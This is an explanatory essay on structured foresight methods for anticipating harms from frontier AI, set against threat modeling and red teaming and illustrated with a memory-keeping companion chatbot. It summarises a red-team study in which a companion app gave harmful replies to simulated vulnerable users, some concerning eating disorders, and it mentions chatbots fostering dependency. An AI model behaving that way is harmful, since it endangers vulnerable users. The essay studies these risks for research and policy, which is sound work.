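# Can structured foresight help developers anticipate harms from frontier AI?

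## What foresight methods, red teaming and threat modeling each do

Structured foresight is a family of repeatable methods for anticipating what a technology may do to people and institutions. It includes expert panels, scenario exercises and formal technology assessments. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, describes forecasting models as projections of past trends that are based on a fixed view of how the system works, and so become less reliable as the world changes. Unlike conventional forecasting, foresight allows for changes in the system itself and produces several possible futures rather than a single projection with a margin of error.

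Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) already have two methods for finding possible failures and harms. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail or cause harm. In threat modeling, they write out step by step how a given actor or fault could lead to a given harm, then choose tests and safeguards to match. Whether foresight adds anything to these depends on what each method involves, which is hard to tell from the names because people use several of them loosely.

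To compare foresight methods, red teaming and threat modeling, suppose a company plans a companion chatbot that remembers its users. It talks with lonely people at any hour and asks weeks later how a job interview went. Products like this already exist, and people have complained about them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers, found that chatbots offered companionship and a safe place to rehearse relationships. It also found chatbots replacing friends, unwanted romantic or sexual turns in conversations, and distress after changes to a chatbot's memory or availability.

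### Six methods of foresight

A technology assessment, the largest undertaking of the six, is a formal study of the wider effects a technology may have, usually done for a government or parliament. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose until it stopped funding the office in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) now does such studies. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes three stages: setting the scope, choosing methods and sources, and gathering evidence from interviews, literature, expert meetings and site visits. The team revises the scope if the evidence shows it needs to, and outside experts comment on the draft. The final report sometimes includes policy options, which GAO deliberately does not rank.

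*Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (Jones, 1972) describes a procedure for tracing a technology's effects on society, which Jones and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation developed for the White House science office. The analyst defines the task, describes the technology, writes down assumptions about the state of society, lists the areas of life the technology may affect, and makes a first analysis of the impacts. The analyst then identifies possible actions and analyzes the impacts more fully, with and without those actions. The procedure centers on a chain of consequences in which each link has a probability, a direction, a size and a delay. For the chatbot, the link from "remembers its users" to "time spent with friends" might be (.4, −, W, 13–24), meaning a 40% chance of a weak decrease within 13 to 24 months. Jones liked this format because a critic can dispute a single link without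 rejecting the whole chain. Jones's worked example, on raising the civil service retirement age, had 11 links, and Jones thought a realistic one might need a hundred or more.

Horizon scanning is the routine search for early signs of change. GO-Science suggests starting with no more than ten scanners, each of whom writes a one-page note a week on something new and why it might matter. Six weeks of this produces about sixty notes. The scanners then meet, place each sign on a grid of likelihood against impact, and include perhaps four to eight in a report. The chatbot company could find signs in public sources, such as a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide or forum posts from users whose companion changed overnight. The company doesn't need a working model of its own, but someone must already have built something similar, and a scan will do badly on harms that have no precursor.

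A Delphi survey collects expert opinion in rounds and shows the experts the group's answers between rounds. Answers are anonymous to reduce bias. In GO-Science's version, a panel of 12 to 16 people starts from one open question, such as "What could go wrong for people who confide in a chatbot that remembers?", and each person offers about ten ideas. The organizers merge the duplicates and send the list back. Each panelist picks a top ten, the organizers keep roughly the most popular 40%, and in the last round the panelists score those for importance and perhaps urgency. The process takes three to six months. It produces a ranked list and, just as usefully, shows where the experts disagree. The scores don't measure likelihood, so a panel can rank blackmail first because it would be so harmful, even if the panelists think it is rare.

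In a scenario exercise, a group works through one or more detailed futures, on paper or by playing roles, to see what follows and what they would need. GO-Science's main method takes at least 8 to 12 people and four or five hours. Participants start with ten or more important but uncertain forces, reduce them to two independent axes, and cross the axes to get four worlds. For the chatbot, one axis might run from "few people have a companion" to "most people do", and the other from "users can take the memory to another company" to "the memory is lost if the company closes". Participants then describe daily life in each world. In the world where nearly everyone has a companion and nobody can move it, a bankruptcy could resemble a mass bereavement, a harm that a list of product risks might easily miss. GO-Science wants its scenarios set at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty, which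 is an awkward fit for a company that will ship its next model within months.

In a futures wheel, which needs only pen and paper, participants write an event in the middle of the page, ask what would happen next if it occurred, and write the answers in a ring around it. They then ask the same question of each answer to build further rings. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on a companion chatbot and three other AI uses, with experts, laypeople and AI agents as participants. They stopped at three rounds because a fourth had proved redundant in a pilot, and they gave participants a written description of each use but no system to try. For a chatbot that remembers conversations, users might tell it things they tell no one else, leaving the company with an archive of secrets that lawyers in divorce cases begin to demand.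 The method's weakness is that each added link makes a chain less likely. If every link has an even chance, a consequence in the third ring has a one in eight chance of arising by that route.

The last of the six, the premortem, is applied to a plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes individually writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan. This works largely because people who would not voice a doubt about the boss's project will explain its failure when told it has already happened. In one of Klein's cases, a man who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take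 hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

Klein also wrote that imagining an event as already past makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that "correctly" is unsupported, because the 1989 experiment behind the figure counted reasons and did not assess their quality. Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 program managers and engineers, in which premortem teams outdid brainstorming teams in the number of risks that an expert panel scored as both creative and plausible. A company can do very well while its users come to harm, so telling the chatbot team only that the product "failed" is not enough. The leader has to describe a failure in which the product sold and a parliamentary committee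 is now investigating what it did to people.

### Threat modeling and red teaming

A futures wheel starts with a technology and maps its possible consequences, while threat modeling, as AI developers practice it, mostly starts with a feared harm and traces how it could happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modeling as a kind of risk modeling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. Developers use the term more broadly, and some apply it to AI systems that misbehave on their own.

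Threat modeling is mainly used in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which severe risks they track, how they test for them and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these. Google DeepMind, for instance, traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. That set becomes the threshold. Tests measure whether a model has reached it, and safeguards follow if it has. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises threat-modeling exercises at intervals and before any model that it expects to go well past the current frontier. Threat modeling can therefore be done before a model exists, but the tests it leads to require the model itself.

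A threat model for the chatbot might concern blackmail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) splits each pathway into discrete, measurable steps and quantifies each one. The same method works here with invented figures. Suppose the company has a million users and thieves get into one account in a thousand (1,000 accounts). One in five of those accounts holds a secret the user would pay to hide (200). The thieves follow up on one in ten of these (20), and half of those targets suffer serious harm, which leaves 10 victims.

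Each step suggests a test or a safeguard, such as testing whether an outsider can extract the memory or checking whether the company needs to store the secret at all. The estimate will be wrong if the steps are treated as independent when they aren't. If thieves target people they already know have something to hide, the one in five chance becomes nearly a certainty, and the estimate rises from 10 victims to about 50. Touzet and colleagues criticize published work on quantifying AI risk because it tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

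Red teaming, as AI companies now practice it, needs a system to attack. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, a companion app with more than 30 million downloads. The work is red teaming, though the paper calls it a safety evaluation. A language model played nine invented users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (an online subculture of men resentful at having no sexual partner). A clinical psychologist had chosen the character descriptions. Companion apps often treat a new account differently from one with a history, so each character made small talk about childhood, work and hobbies before the 25 risky scenarios began. Each scenario was capped at 15 turns. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and the share reached 62.5% in scenarios where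 a character with an eating disorder talked about compensating for eating.

No workshop can produce evidence like that. But Juneja and Lomidze drew their scenarios from earlier research on companion apps and mental health, so the harms were already known. A 15-turn conversation also cannot show how a year of nightly conversations affects a person's friendships.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the focus on finished models has narrowed the original idea of red teaming. They trace the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used red pieces for the enemy, and then to Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army turned it into general training in how to challenge assumptions. They want AI red teaming to start when a project begins, before there is a working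 model, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all and what happens if the product works technically but fails socially.

### Where the methods overlap

These methods overlap. A threat model contains small scenarios, since each pathway from hazard to harm describes a possible future. Majumdar and colleagues recommend premortems before development begins, and they give red teams nearly the same question as Klein's: "What did we do, or fail to do, that could lead to failure?" GAO has used Delphi surveys in its assessments, and GO-Science suggests drawing a futures wheel during a horizon scan.

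| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Working model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | A technology, a policy question, documents and interviews | A report on effects, sometimes with policy options | No |
| Horizon scanning | News, research, forum posts | A short list of changes to watch | No, but something similar must exist |
| Delphi survey | One open question and a panel of experts | A ranked list and a map of disagreement | No |
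| Scenario exercise | Uncertain forces that matter | Several described futures | No |
| Futures wheel | A short description of the technology | Branching chains of consequences | No |
| Premortem | A project plan | Reasons the project could fail | No |
| Threat model | A feared harm, and an actor or fault | A pathway, with tests and safeguards | No, but its tests need one |
| Red teaming (current AI practice) | A system and ideas about how it might fail | Recorded failures and their frequency | Yes |

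In practice, the methods differ mostly in the range of harms they cover. As of December 2025, the most common threat models in the twelve frameworks concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few developers add manipulation or persuasion. Most of the frameworks don't clearly cover a case where someone stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company.

### Naming, estimating and preparing

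Much of the argument about foresight comes from treating naming, estimating and preparing for harms as one task. Naming a harm means stating what could happen and to whom, such as "users will grieve if an update wipes the memory." Estimating it means giving its likelihood and severity, such as "two users in a hundred, for several weeks." Preparing for it means deciding in advance what to do, such as keeping a backup and giving a month's notice.

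People can do one of these jobs and skip another. *ZifaMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI companions, names privacy, dependency, manipulation and false belief as risks that better memory can intensify. It then proposes safeguards, such as memory that users can inspect, correct and delete, without estimating how likely the risks are. Preparation can even help against a harm that nobody named. For example, a backup that engineers built to protect against hackers can also restore users' data after a botched update.

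GO-Science states that scenarios are not predictions, so it makes little sense to fault one for not coming true. It follows scenarios with a "stress test", in which the group checks its plan against each scenario and writes contingency plans for where it would fail. It would be fair to fault the exercise if the group came out no better prepared. But a developer with a limited budget also has to choose among harms, and naming them isn't enough for that. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios can't support real trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates leave out a lot when used without scenarios.

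They also warn against treating a test score as an estimate of risk, because a model's capabilities are only one factor in what will happen. The same warning applies to the Replika result, where 15.2% is the share of harmful replies in conversations that researchers designed to be risky, not the chance that a user comes to harm.

### Recall, precision and lead time

Judging whether foresight works requires a way to score it. Suppose an assessment of the chatbot with memory lists 40 possible harms in January 2027. Over the next five years, 10 of them occur, along with 5 that were not on the list.

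Recall is the share of actual harms that the assessors had named in advance (10 of 15, or 67%). Precision is the share of named harms that occurred (10 of 40, or 25%). Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm. If the assessment warned in January 2027 that losing the memory would distress users, and an update wiped it in March 2028, the lead time was fourteen months. A developer could build an export button in that time, but a legislature probably couldn't pass a law.

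Raising recall tends to lower precision. If the assessors had padded their list to 200 entries, they might have caught 14 of the 15 harms, a recall of 93%, but precision would have dropped to 7%, and few managers will act on a list that long.

Precision and recall can both mislead. Precision falls when a warning works, because a harm that the company prevents counts as one that never occurred. It also falls when assessors correctly list unlikely harms, since nine in ten harms with a true probability of 10% should not occur. Recall depends on who counts the harms and when they stop counting, and an entry as vague as "users may become unhappy" will match almost anything. Both measures also treat all harms as equal, though the five that the assessors missed might include the worst.

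### Four views

Informed people disagree about how much structured foresight a frontier developer should do. Advocates say it widens the search for harms while the developer can still change the design. Skeptics say nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on in enough detail to guide the design. Others would put the effort into testing, threat models and staged release (giving a system to a few users first and watching what happens) because they think these work better. Still others think there are already plenty of warnings, and the problem is that the people who could act on them ignore them.

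## The case that foresight widens the search for harms while designs can still change

People who favor structured foresight argue from four premises:

1. Many harms come from how people and institutions use a technology, and would arise even if the product worked as intended.
2. Designers tend to share training and interests, so they overlook the same harms.
3. A structured procedure that brings in other kinds of people exposes some of what the designers overlooked.
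4. A design costs less to change early than after release.

If all four are true, a developer should run foresight exercises before it settles a design, whatever testing it does later. The argument requires only that these exercises identify some harms the developer would otherwise have missed, early enough to act on them. They don't have to identify most harms or predict when harms will happen.

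### Harm without a fault

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, imagine that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a mental health chatbot to veterans waiting for a counseling appointment. Even if the chatbot passed every test and never gave a bad answer, some veterans might come to depend on it and drop out of human counseling. The department might then cite heavy use of the app as a reason to cut in-person services, and a veteran who never wanted a chatbot would lose a counselor. A red team could miss this harm because the transcripts would contain no errors.

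The World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (2026), a foresight guide for people who work on online safety, describes a similar pattern in companion chatbots. Harm often builds up as dependency or gradual escalation without any single message breaking a rule, so it is hard to detect or report. These examples make the premise plausible, but they don't show what share of AI harms arise this way.

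### What designers overlook

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked researchers to include a statement on the social impact of their work with each paper. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) reviews the statements in 35 of the accepted papers. Some researchers took "harm" to mean an obstacle to deploying the technology, or associated it only with war and mass disaster. Others assumed that users might have bad intentions but developers would not, or wrote the statement as a sales pitch. One team conceded that a failure of its method might confuse engineers, but ruled out any negative consequences for society. The people these researchers overlooked were typically from minority groups.

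The sample is small, and Boyarskaya and colleagues describe themes without saying how common each was. The researchers they studied also had an interest in making their own papers look good. Some may have recognized the harms but not reported them, in which case they needed a reason to disclose harms more than help imagining them.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also warn that even a well-researched checklist can narrow what people imagine, because it tends to be general and its writers' norms stay hidden. They recommend asking who is affected, including people who never use the system (an academic whom students rate on a website, for instance), and then bringing those people into the discussion. Katzman and colleagues make the same point about the veterans' chatbot. Transgender veterans who help plan it may notice that it handles their situation badly, which engineers working down a list could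 easily miss.

### Why early changes should cost less

Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, accepts that nobody can accurately predict the outcomes of technological change, but thinks waiting is no better. Early choices shape later ones and can rule out better versions of a technology before anyone has tried them. In the companion chatbot from the previous examples, engineers might store everyone's memories in one pool or give each user a separate file. Before launch, they might settle the choice in an afternoon. Once the chatbot has a million users and several other features built on the pool, switching to separate files could take months.

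This premise is weaker for software than it was for chemical plants, since a developer can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. It is strongest where other people have already built on a decision or where nobody can reverse it. A company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and it can't easily undo the attachment a user has formed to an AI companion over a year.

### Practicing for several futures

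The best-developed theory behind this case is anticipatory governance, which grew out of American research on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). A 2003 law required the government's nanotechnology program to take account of social concerns. The National Science Foundation then gave a center at Arizona State University $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, according to Guston, its director. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines the theory's aim as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) repeats the qualification "while such management is still possible".

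Guston distinguishes "anticipate" from "predict". The word "anticipate" comes from the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and Guston connects it with "capacity". In a scenario exercise, participants discuss several plausible futures. Similarly, people who run a fire drill may discover that a door sticks, even though they don't expect a fire that day.

Anticipatory governance combines foresight with two other activities: engagement, in which members of the public deliberate about a technology, and integration, in which social scientists work closely with engineers. Barben, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008) that the three have to be done together. For example, members of the public need a described future to discuss, and their views won't influence a design unless someone brings them to the engineers.

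One of the center's scenario workshops included a laboratory that was building a tabletop device to find early signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result. The theory predicts this effect, but one success reported by the organizers is weak evidence.

Critics have charged that working so closely with scientists makes anticipatory governance complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. An AI company's foresight staff would face the same pressure if their jobs depended on the product's launch. Guston replies to these critics that giving a voice to people who previously had none may not be a complete solution, but it can push technology in a more humane direction.

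Constructive technology assessment, a related approach developed mainly in the Netherlands and Denmark, applies similar ideas to the design process itself, whereas GAO's technology assessments end in a report. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip (1997) shift the effort away from assessing impacts and toward broadening how people design and introduce a technology. The purpose of technology assessment, they write, is to "reduce the human costs of trial and error learning" (quoted in Kuhlmann, *Constructive Technology Assessment*).

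In *Towards new forms of participatory technology development*, Schot describes the method as bringing all the interested parties together early and throughout the design process. For the companion chatbot, that could mean inviting a school counselor, a parent and someone whose last companion app shut down to the meeting where engineers decide how to store memories. *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* describes a three-step version, tried on a nanotechnology case, in which participants work with scenarios that include different ways to develop the technology further.

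### Fisher's laboratory studies

The most direct evidence that outsiders can change technical decisions comes from Erik Fisher, who worked alongside engineers in a University of Colorado laboratory as part of a 33-month study. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) found no evidence that the researchers had previously discussed the risks or wider effects of their work when they set priorities, wrote proposals or designed experiments.

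Fisher's method was to work through a decision a researcher was facing by discussing the opportunity or problem, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the outcome. One researcher wanted to grow carbon nanotubes in a fiber and could think of only one catalyst, ferrocene, which was messy. Discussing alternatives produced another candidate, a magnetic liquid called ferrofluid. The ferrocene experiment failed but the ferrofluid worked, and the technique went into a doctoral dissertation in 2007.

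Fisher worked closely with three researchers in this laboratory. All three became more aware of the choices in their work, by Fisher's measure, and two who had resisted the discussions came to support them. Only one changed practices related to health, safety or the environment. That researcher introduced the new catalyst, altered the experimental setup and the disposal method, and wrote safety rules.

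Fisher and Guston then tried the method elsewhere. The National Science Foundation granted them $540,000 over three years, according to *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a project page from CSPO, the Arizona policy center where both worked. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a design of 20 laboratory studies in ten countries. Ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities each joined two comparable laboratories in different places, typically for twelve weeks at a time. They watched how researchers made decisions, regularly went through Fisher's questions with them and told them what they had observed.

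Researchers often began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of an exercise, a participant in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used Fisher's method, describes the intended sequence. An assumption first influences the work without anyone noticing. The researcher then becomes aware of it and may deliberately change the work.

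Some of the changes were small. In one laboratory, several people started wearing lab coats again after a student's presentation set off an argument about safety. In another, a researcher dismissed a conversation about disposal as "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal trash and called a meeting on whether to treat them as hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle the question. Another researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After tests of the wet cycle found nothing, the researcher switched to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier exercise, and those tests revealed much more.

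Fisher and Guston mention changes in practice in at least six of the ten students' studies. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and that these were connected to what the graduate student involved wanted from the research.

These studies are good evidence that an outsider's questions can change technical work while it is under way, but weaker evidence that the changes protect the public. Lab coats and safety rules mainly protect researchers, although the disposal and detergent cases have effects beyond the laboratory. Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the studies can't show how much would have changed without one. The people who ran the program have also done much of the evaluation. Fisher and Guston, for example, co-wrote *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*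 (Radetz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019), which reviews the Arizona center's work. A university laboratory can also spare an hour for such questions more easily than a company racing a competitor to release a model.

### Versions for AI developers

Katzman and colleagues combine anticipatory governance with futures studies and safety engineering in a four-stage process for AI practitioners:

- **Planning:** The team decides whom to involve, what system to analyze, which kinds of effects to look for, which methods to use and how it will respond to what it finds.
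- **Foresight:** The team works out possible consequences and judges how likely and how desirable they are.
- **Action and governance:** The team reduces the harms it can, seeks help with those outside its control and sets up monitoring for the rest. If too much risk remains, it considers stopping.
- **Evaluation:** The team reviews how well it did all this and looks for ways to improve.

Katzman and colleagues emphasize planning most because it limits what the later stages can find. If the team defines the veterans' system as an app, it will probably study the app's answers. If the definition also includes the clinic, the team might notice the threat to in-person counseling.

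The World Economic Forum focuses on changes outside the company, since most organizations already assess the risks of their own product changes. In its running example, cheap kits for faking a trusted person's voice or face become common. A team traces how a criminal might choose a target, collect voice samples, build a false identity, win the target's trust and then ask for a money transfer or a password reset. It looks for two to four points where a small obstacle could stop the fraud. Depending on how well existing safeguards cover the harm, the company may tighten them, run tests, build new safeguards or set tripwires for something it can't predict.

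Much of this method is threat modeling. It widens the search at an earlier step, when the team scans for outside changes and takes reports from researchers and civil society groups. The method only loosely fits the premise of finding harms while designs can still change, because a new criminal tool may appear years after a product has shipped.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer repeatedly asks what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives. For instance, a scenario in which retraining helps workers displaced by AI becomes less plausible if AI can soon do the new jobs too. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before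 a certain milestone, then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. It added an urgent program earlier in the scenario to build that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

The chatbot company could test its promises in the same way. Suppose it has promised users a month's notice before any shutdown. Anyone who writes a scenario in which the company goes bankrupt has to explain who pays for the servers during that month, and will probably conclude that the company needs to set money aside now.

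The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a plausible success story isn't enough to show that a policy is good. Writing one can also make people overconfident or too attached to a single future, so the project recommends policies that would work in many scenarios. Writing these stories is better for finding weaknesses in a planned response than for finding harms nobody has thought of.

### Can anyone test a claim about preparation?

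Katzman and colleagues argue that nobody should judge an exercise by whether its predictions came true, because a prevented harm looks like a false alarm. But that can make the case for foresight impossible to refute, and so too weak to justify a manager spending a week on it. If the harm occurs, advocates can say the exercise prepared people for it. If the harm doesn't occur, they can say the exercise may have prevented it, and if something else goes wrong, they can say it made people more adaptable.

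Katzman and colleagues would instead judge the process by how the team ran the exercise, what it documented and whether it acted on the results. They would even have policymakers hold developers liable for foreseeable harms if the developers skipped steps or did them badly. Regulators can check whether the steps were done, and the records are useful after an accident. But a team could complete all four stages conscientiously, learn nothing its engineers didn't already know, and still earn full marks in an evaluation of the process alone.

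A company could directly test whether foresight widens the search for harms, even if the exercise produces no predictions. Before release, it could seal two lists of possible harms, one from a foresight group and one from its threat modelers and red teams. Two years later, outside judges who don't know which list each item came from could mark the harms that occurred. Any of these that appear only on the foresight list would be real harms that the existing methods missed.

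When a company prevents a predicted harm, it is harder to tell whether the prediction was right, but competitors' products can provide evidence. Suppose the foresight group warns that users will grieve if an update wipes the chatbot's memory, and the company adds a backup. If a rival without a backup wipes its chatbot's memory and users are distraught, the warning was probably sound. A company could also test whether foresight improves preparation by giving a randomly chosen half of its product teams a scenario exercise and later putting every team through the same simulated emergency. The World Economic Forum already recommends keeping a log of decisions and a register of assumptions that includes what would disprove them, and both would help with these tests.

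An added yield near zero across twenty or so varied products would count heavily against the advocates' case. If engineers working alone, with the same method and hours, named as many of the eventual harms as a mixed group did, the argument for varied participants would fail, though the procedure might still be useful. A developer would also have much less reason to act before it had evidence from real users if the decision logs showed that foresight rarely changed a design before release, or that the changes it prompted would have cost about the same a year later.

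## The case that harms cannot be foreseen in useful detail early on

The British scholar David Collingridge made the best-known argument against early foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a harm, people have to know about it while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought they rarely do. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

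*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, changing how people built or used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, let alone the harm from leaded gasoline, which refiners had not yet begun to sell. Today the harms are obvious, but a city that wants fewer cars also has to change its roads, housing and bus routes. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies have come to depend on the one people want to change.

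The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that little is known about a young technology's effects because the technology keeps changing, and its effects appear only as people turn it into products, use it widely and build it into economic life. For example, testing a companion chatbot with twenty people can't show its makers what happens when half a school class confides in one.

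Collingridge expected attempts at better prediction to fail because he thought decisions about new technologies were made under ignorance, not risk. Someone who bets on dice faces risk, because they know the possible results and the odds, but a carmaker in 1908 could not even have listed the possible results. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, quote his book's statement that a technology's future development "cannot be foreseen in any detail".

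### Making mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge's own remedy was to keep technology correctable. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little lasting damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. That work recommends keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. The chatbot company could follow this advice by renting servers by the month and letting users export their saved memories in a format that rival apps can read.

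Collingridge studied prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. These projects took years to build, came in large units, tied up a lot of capital and needed special infrastructure, so mistakes were slow and expensive to fix. The cases show that inflexibility is harmful, but they are weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the problems. Establishing that would require checking what people predicted at the time.

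Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume high demand and build plenty of power stations. Consumers get used to the ample supply and use more, so the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Such a forecast would score well on precision even though it involved no foresight.

Croy mainly objects that correctability costs money, and deciding how much to buy requires some prediction. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Collingridge had already argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what it will encounter. This helps a developer identify the more flexible design, but not decide whether the flexibility is worth its price. Liebert and Schmidt add that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might lead people to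 stop developing new technologies altogether.

Croy thinks there are degrees of knowledge between ignorance and hindsight. An analyst in 1990 could have forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the gasoline car. When knowledge is scarce, Croy recommends developing several alternatives and making sure some of them can be corrected.

Croy is right that the remedy needs some foresight, but it may not need much. Suppose deleting old memories would cost the chatbot company $200,000 and prevent a leak that would cost $5 million. Deletion pays for itself if the chance of a leak is above 4%. To decide, the company needs to be able to tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance, but it doesn't need to know who would steal the data or when.

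### Nordmann's "if and then"

Collingridge thought early forecasts were too poor to act on. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought they also do harm. His *If and Then* (2007) criticizes ethicists who debated how nanotechnology might one day transform human beings. They argue, for example, that if science can extend life indefinitely, then anyone who objects to the research is letting people die. Such arguments treat the "if" as fact and call for action now, although nobody has shown that the technology is coming. Because people can attend to only so many ethical concerns, he argues, an imagined future takes attention from problems that already exist.

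Nordmann also argues that questions about radically enhanced humans are unintelligible, because nobody today is in a position to judge such a life. That objection is weak when applied to worries about chatbots and loneliness.

One of Nordmann's examples comes from a workshop on brain implants that let paralyzed people spell out words. The implants transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that "a similar rate of progress" might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the two data points support almost any forecast. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would reach about 2,000 letters a minute by 2014, which is faster than anyone talks.

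Nordmann accepts some thinking about the future, such as the response to global warming. People first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. Nordmann wants ethicists to examine the visions behind research that is already funded, and to ask why anyone should now accept the promises in them.

A 2007 book on nanoethics defended speculation, arguing that even remote scenarios deserve attention if they are disruptive enough, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) answers that speculation takes attention away from present problems. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used for Parkinson's disease and which can alter a patient's mood and even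 personality.

Neither side can settle this in general. A 1% chance of a disaster a thousand times as bad as some present harm carries ten times the expected harm. But an hour of thought may do far more to reduce the present harm, because people can see what needs fixing. Nordmann and Rip also don't count how much work went to each kind of topic. They report more than 100 papers and reports on nanotechnology's ethical and social side within about six years, which suggests that the total amount of attention can grow.

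Grunwald, a philosopher in the same debate, accepts speculation if people are clear about what kind of knowledge it is, but regards it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. A developer could apply this by labeling each entry on a list of harms as a forecast or a thought experiment.

Nordmann's own examples are a useful test of the argument. They included proposals to adapt criminal law to increasingly independent machines. Nordmann also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking readers in 2006 to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years, arguing that failing to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. Twenty years later, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) advises governments on the damage that increasingly autonomous AI agents may do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in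 responses to AI*, expect institutions to slow AI's effects on society, but they too call advanced AI transformative and are testing whether it can automate AI research.

Nordmann's point about the burden of proof may still be sound, and many speculations from the same period deserved no more attention than they got. But anyone who dismisses whatever seems incredible today will also dismiss the developments that matter most when they arrive. Nordmann's advice to examine the visions behind funded research works better here. Many AI chief executives now predict a century of progress within a few years, so by that test their predictions deserve scrutiny.

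### What detail costs

Like a chain in a futures wheel, any detailed forecast becomes less likely with each added link. Suppose someone at the chatbot company tells this story:

1. The chatbot attracts a million users.
2. The company runs out of money anyway.
3. An insurer buys it.
4. The insurer searches the users' memories for signs of depression.
5. It raises the premiums of the people it finds.

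If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. Even at 90% a step, the chance is only 59%. Yet added detail makes a scenario easier to picture, and experiments have found that scenarios can distort people's sense of the odds.

By the same arithmetic, forecasts about kinds of harm are more likely to be right than detailed stories. Suppose outsiders could obtain users' secrets and exploit them by five separate routes, each with a 17% chance of happening. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 60%. If all five depend on the chatbot first attracting a million users, the chance falls to about 52%. Both figures are well above the chance of the insurer story, and the company could reduce the danger on every route by storing fewer secrets.

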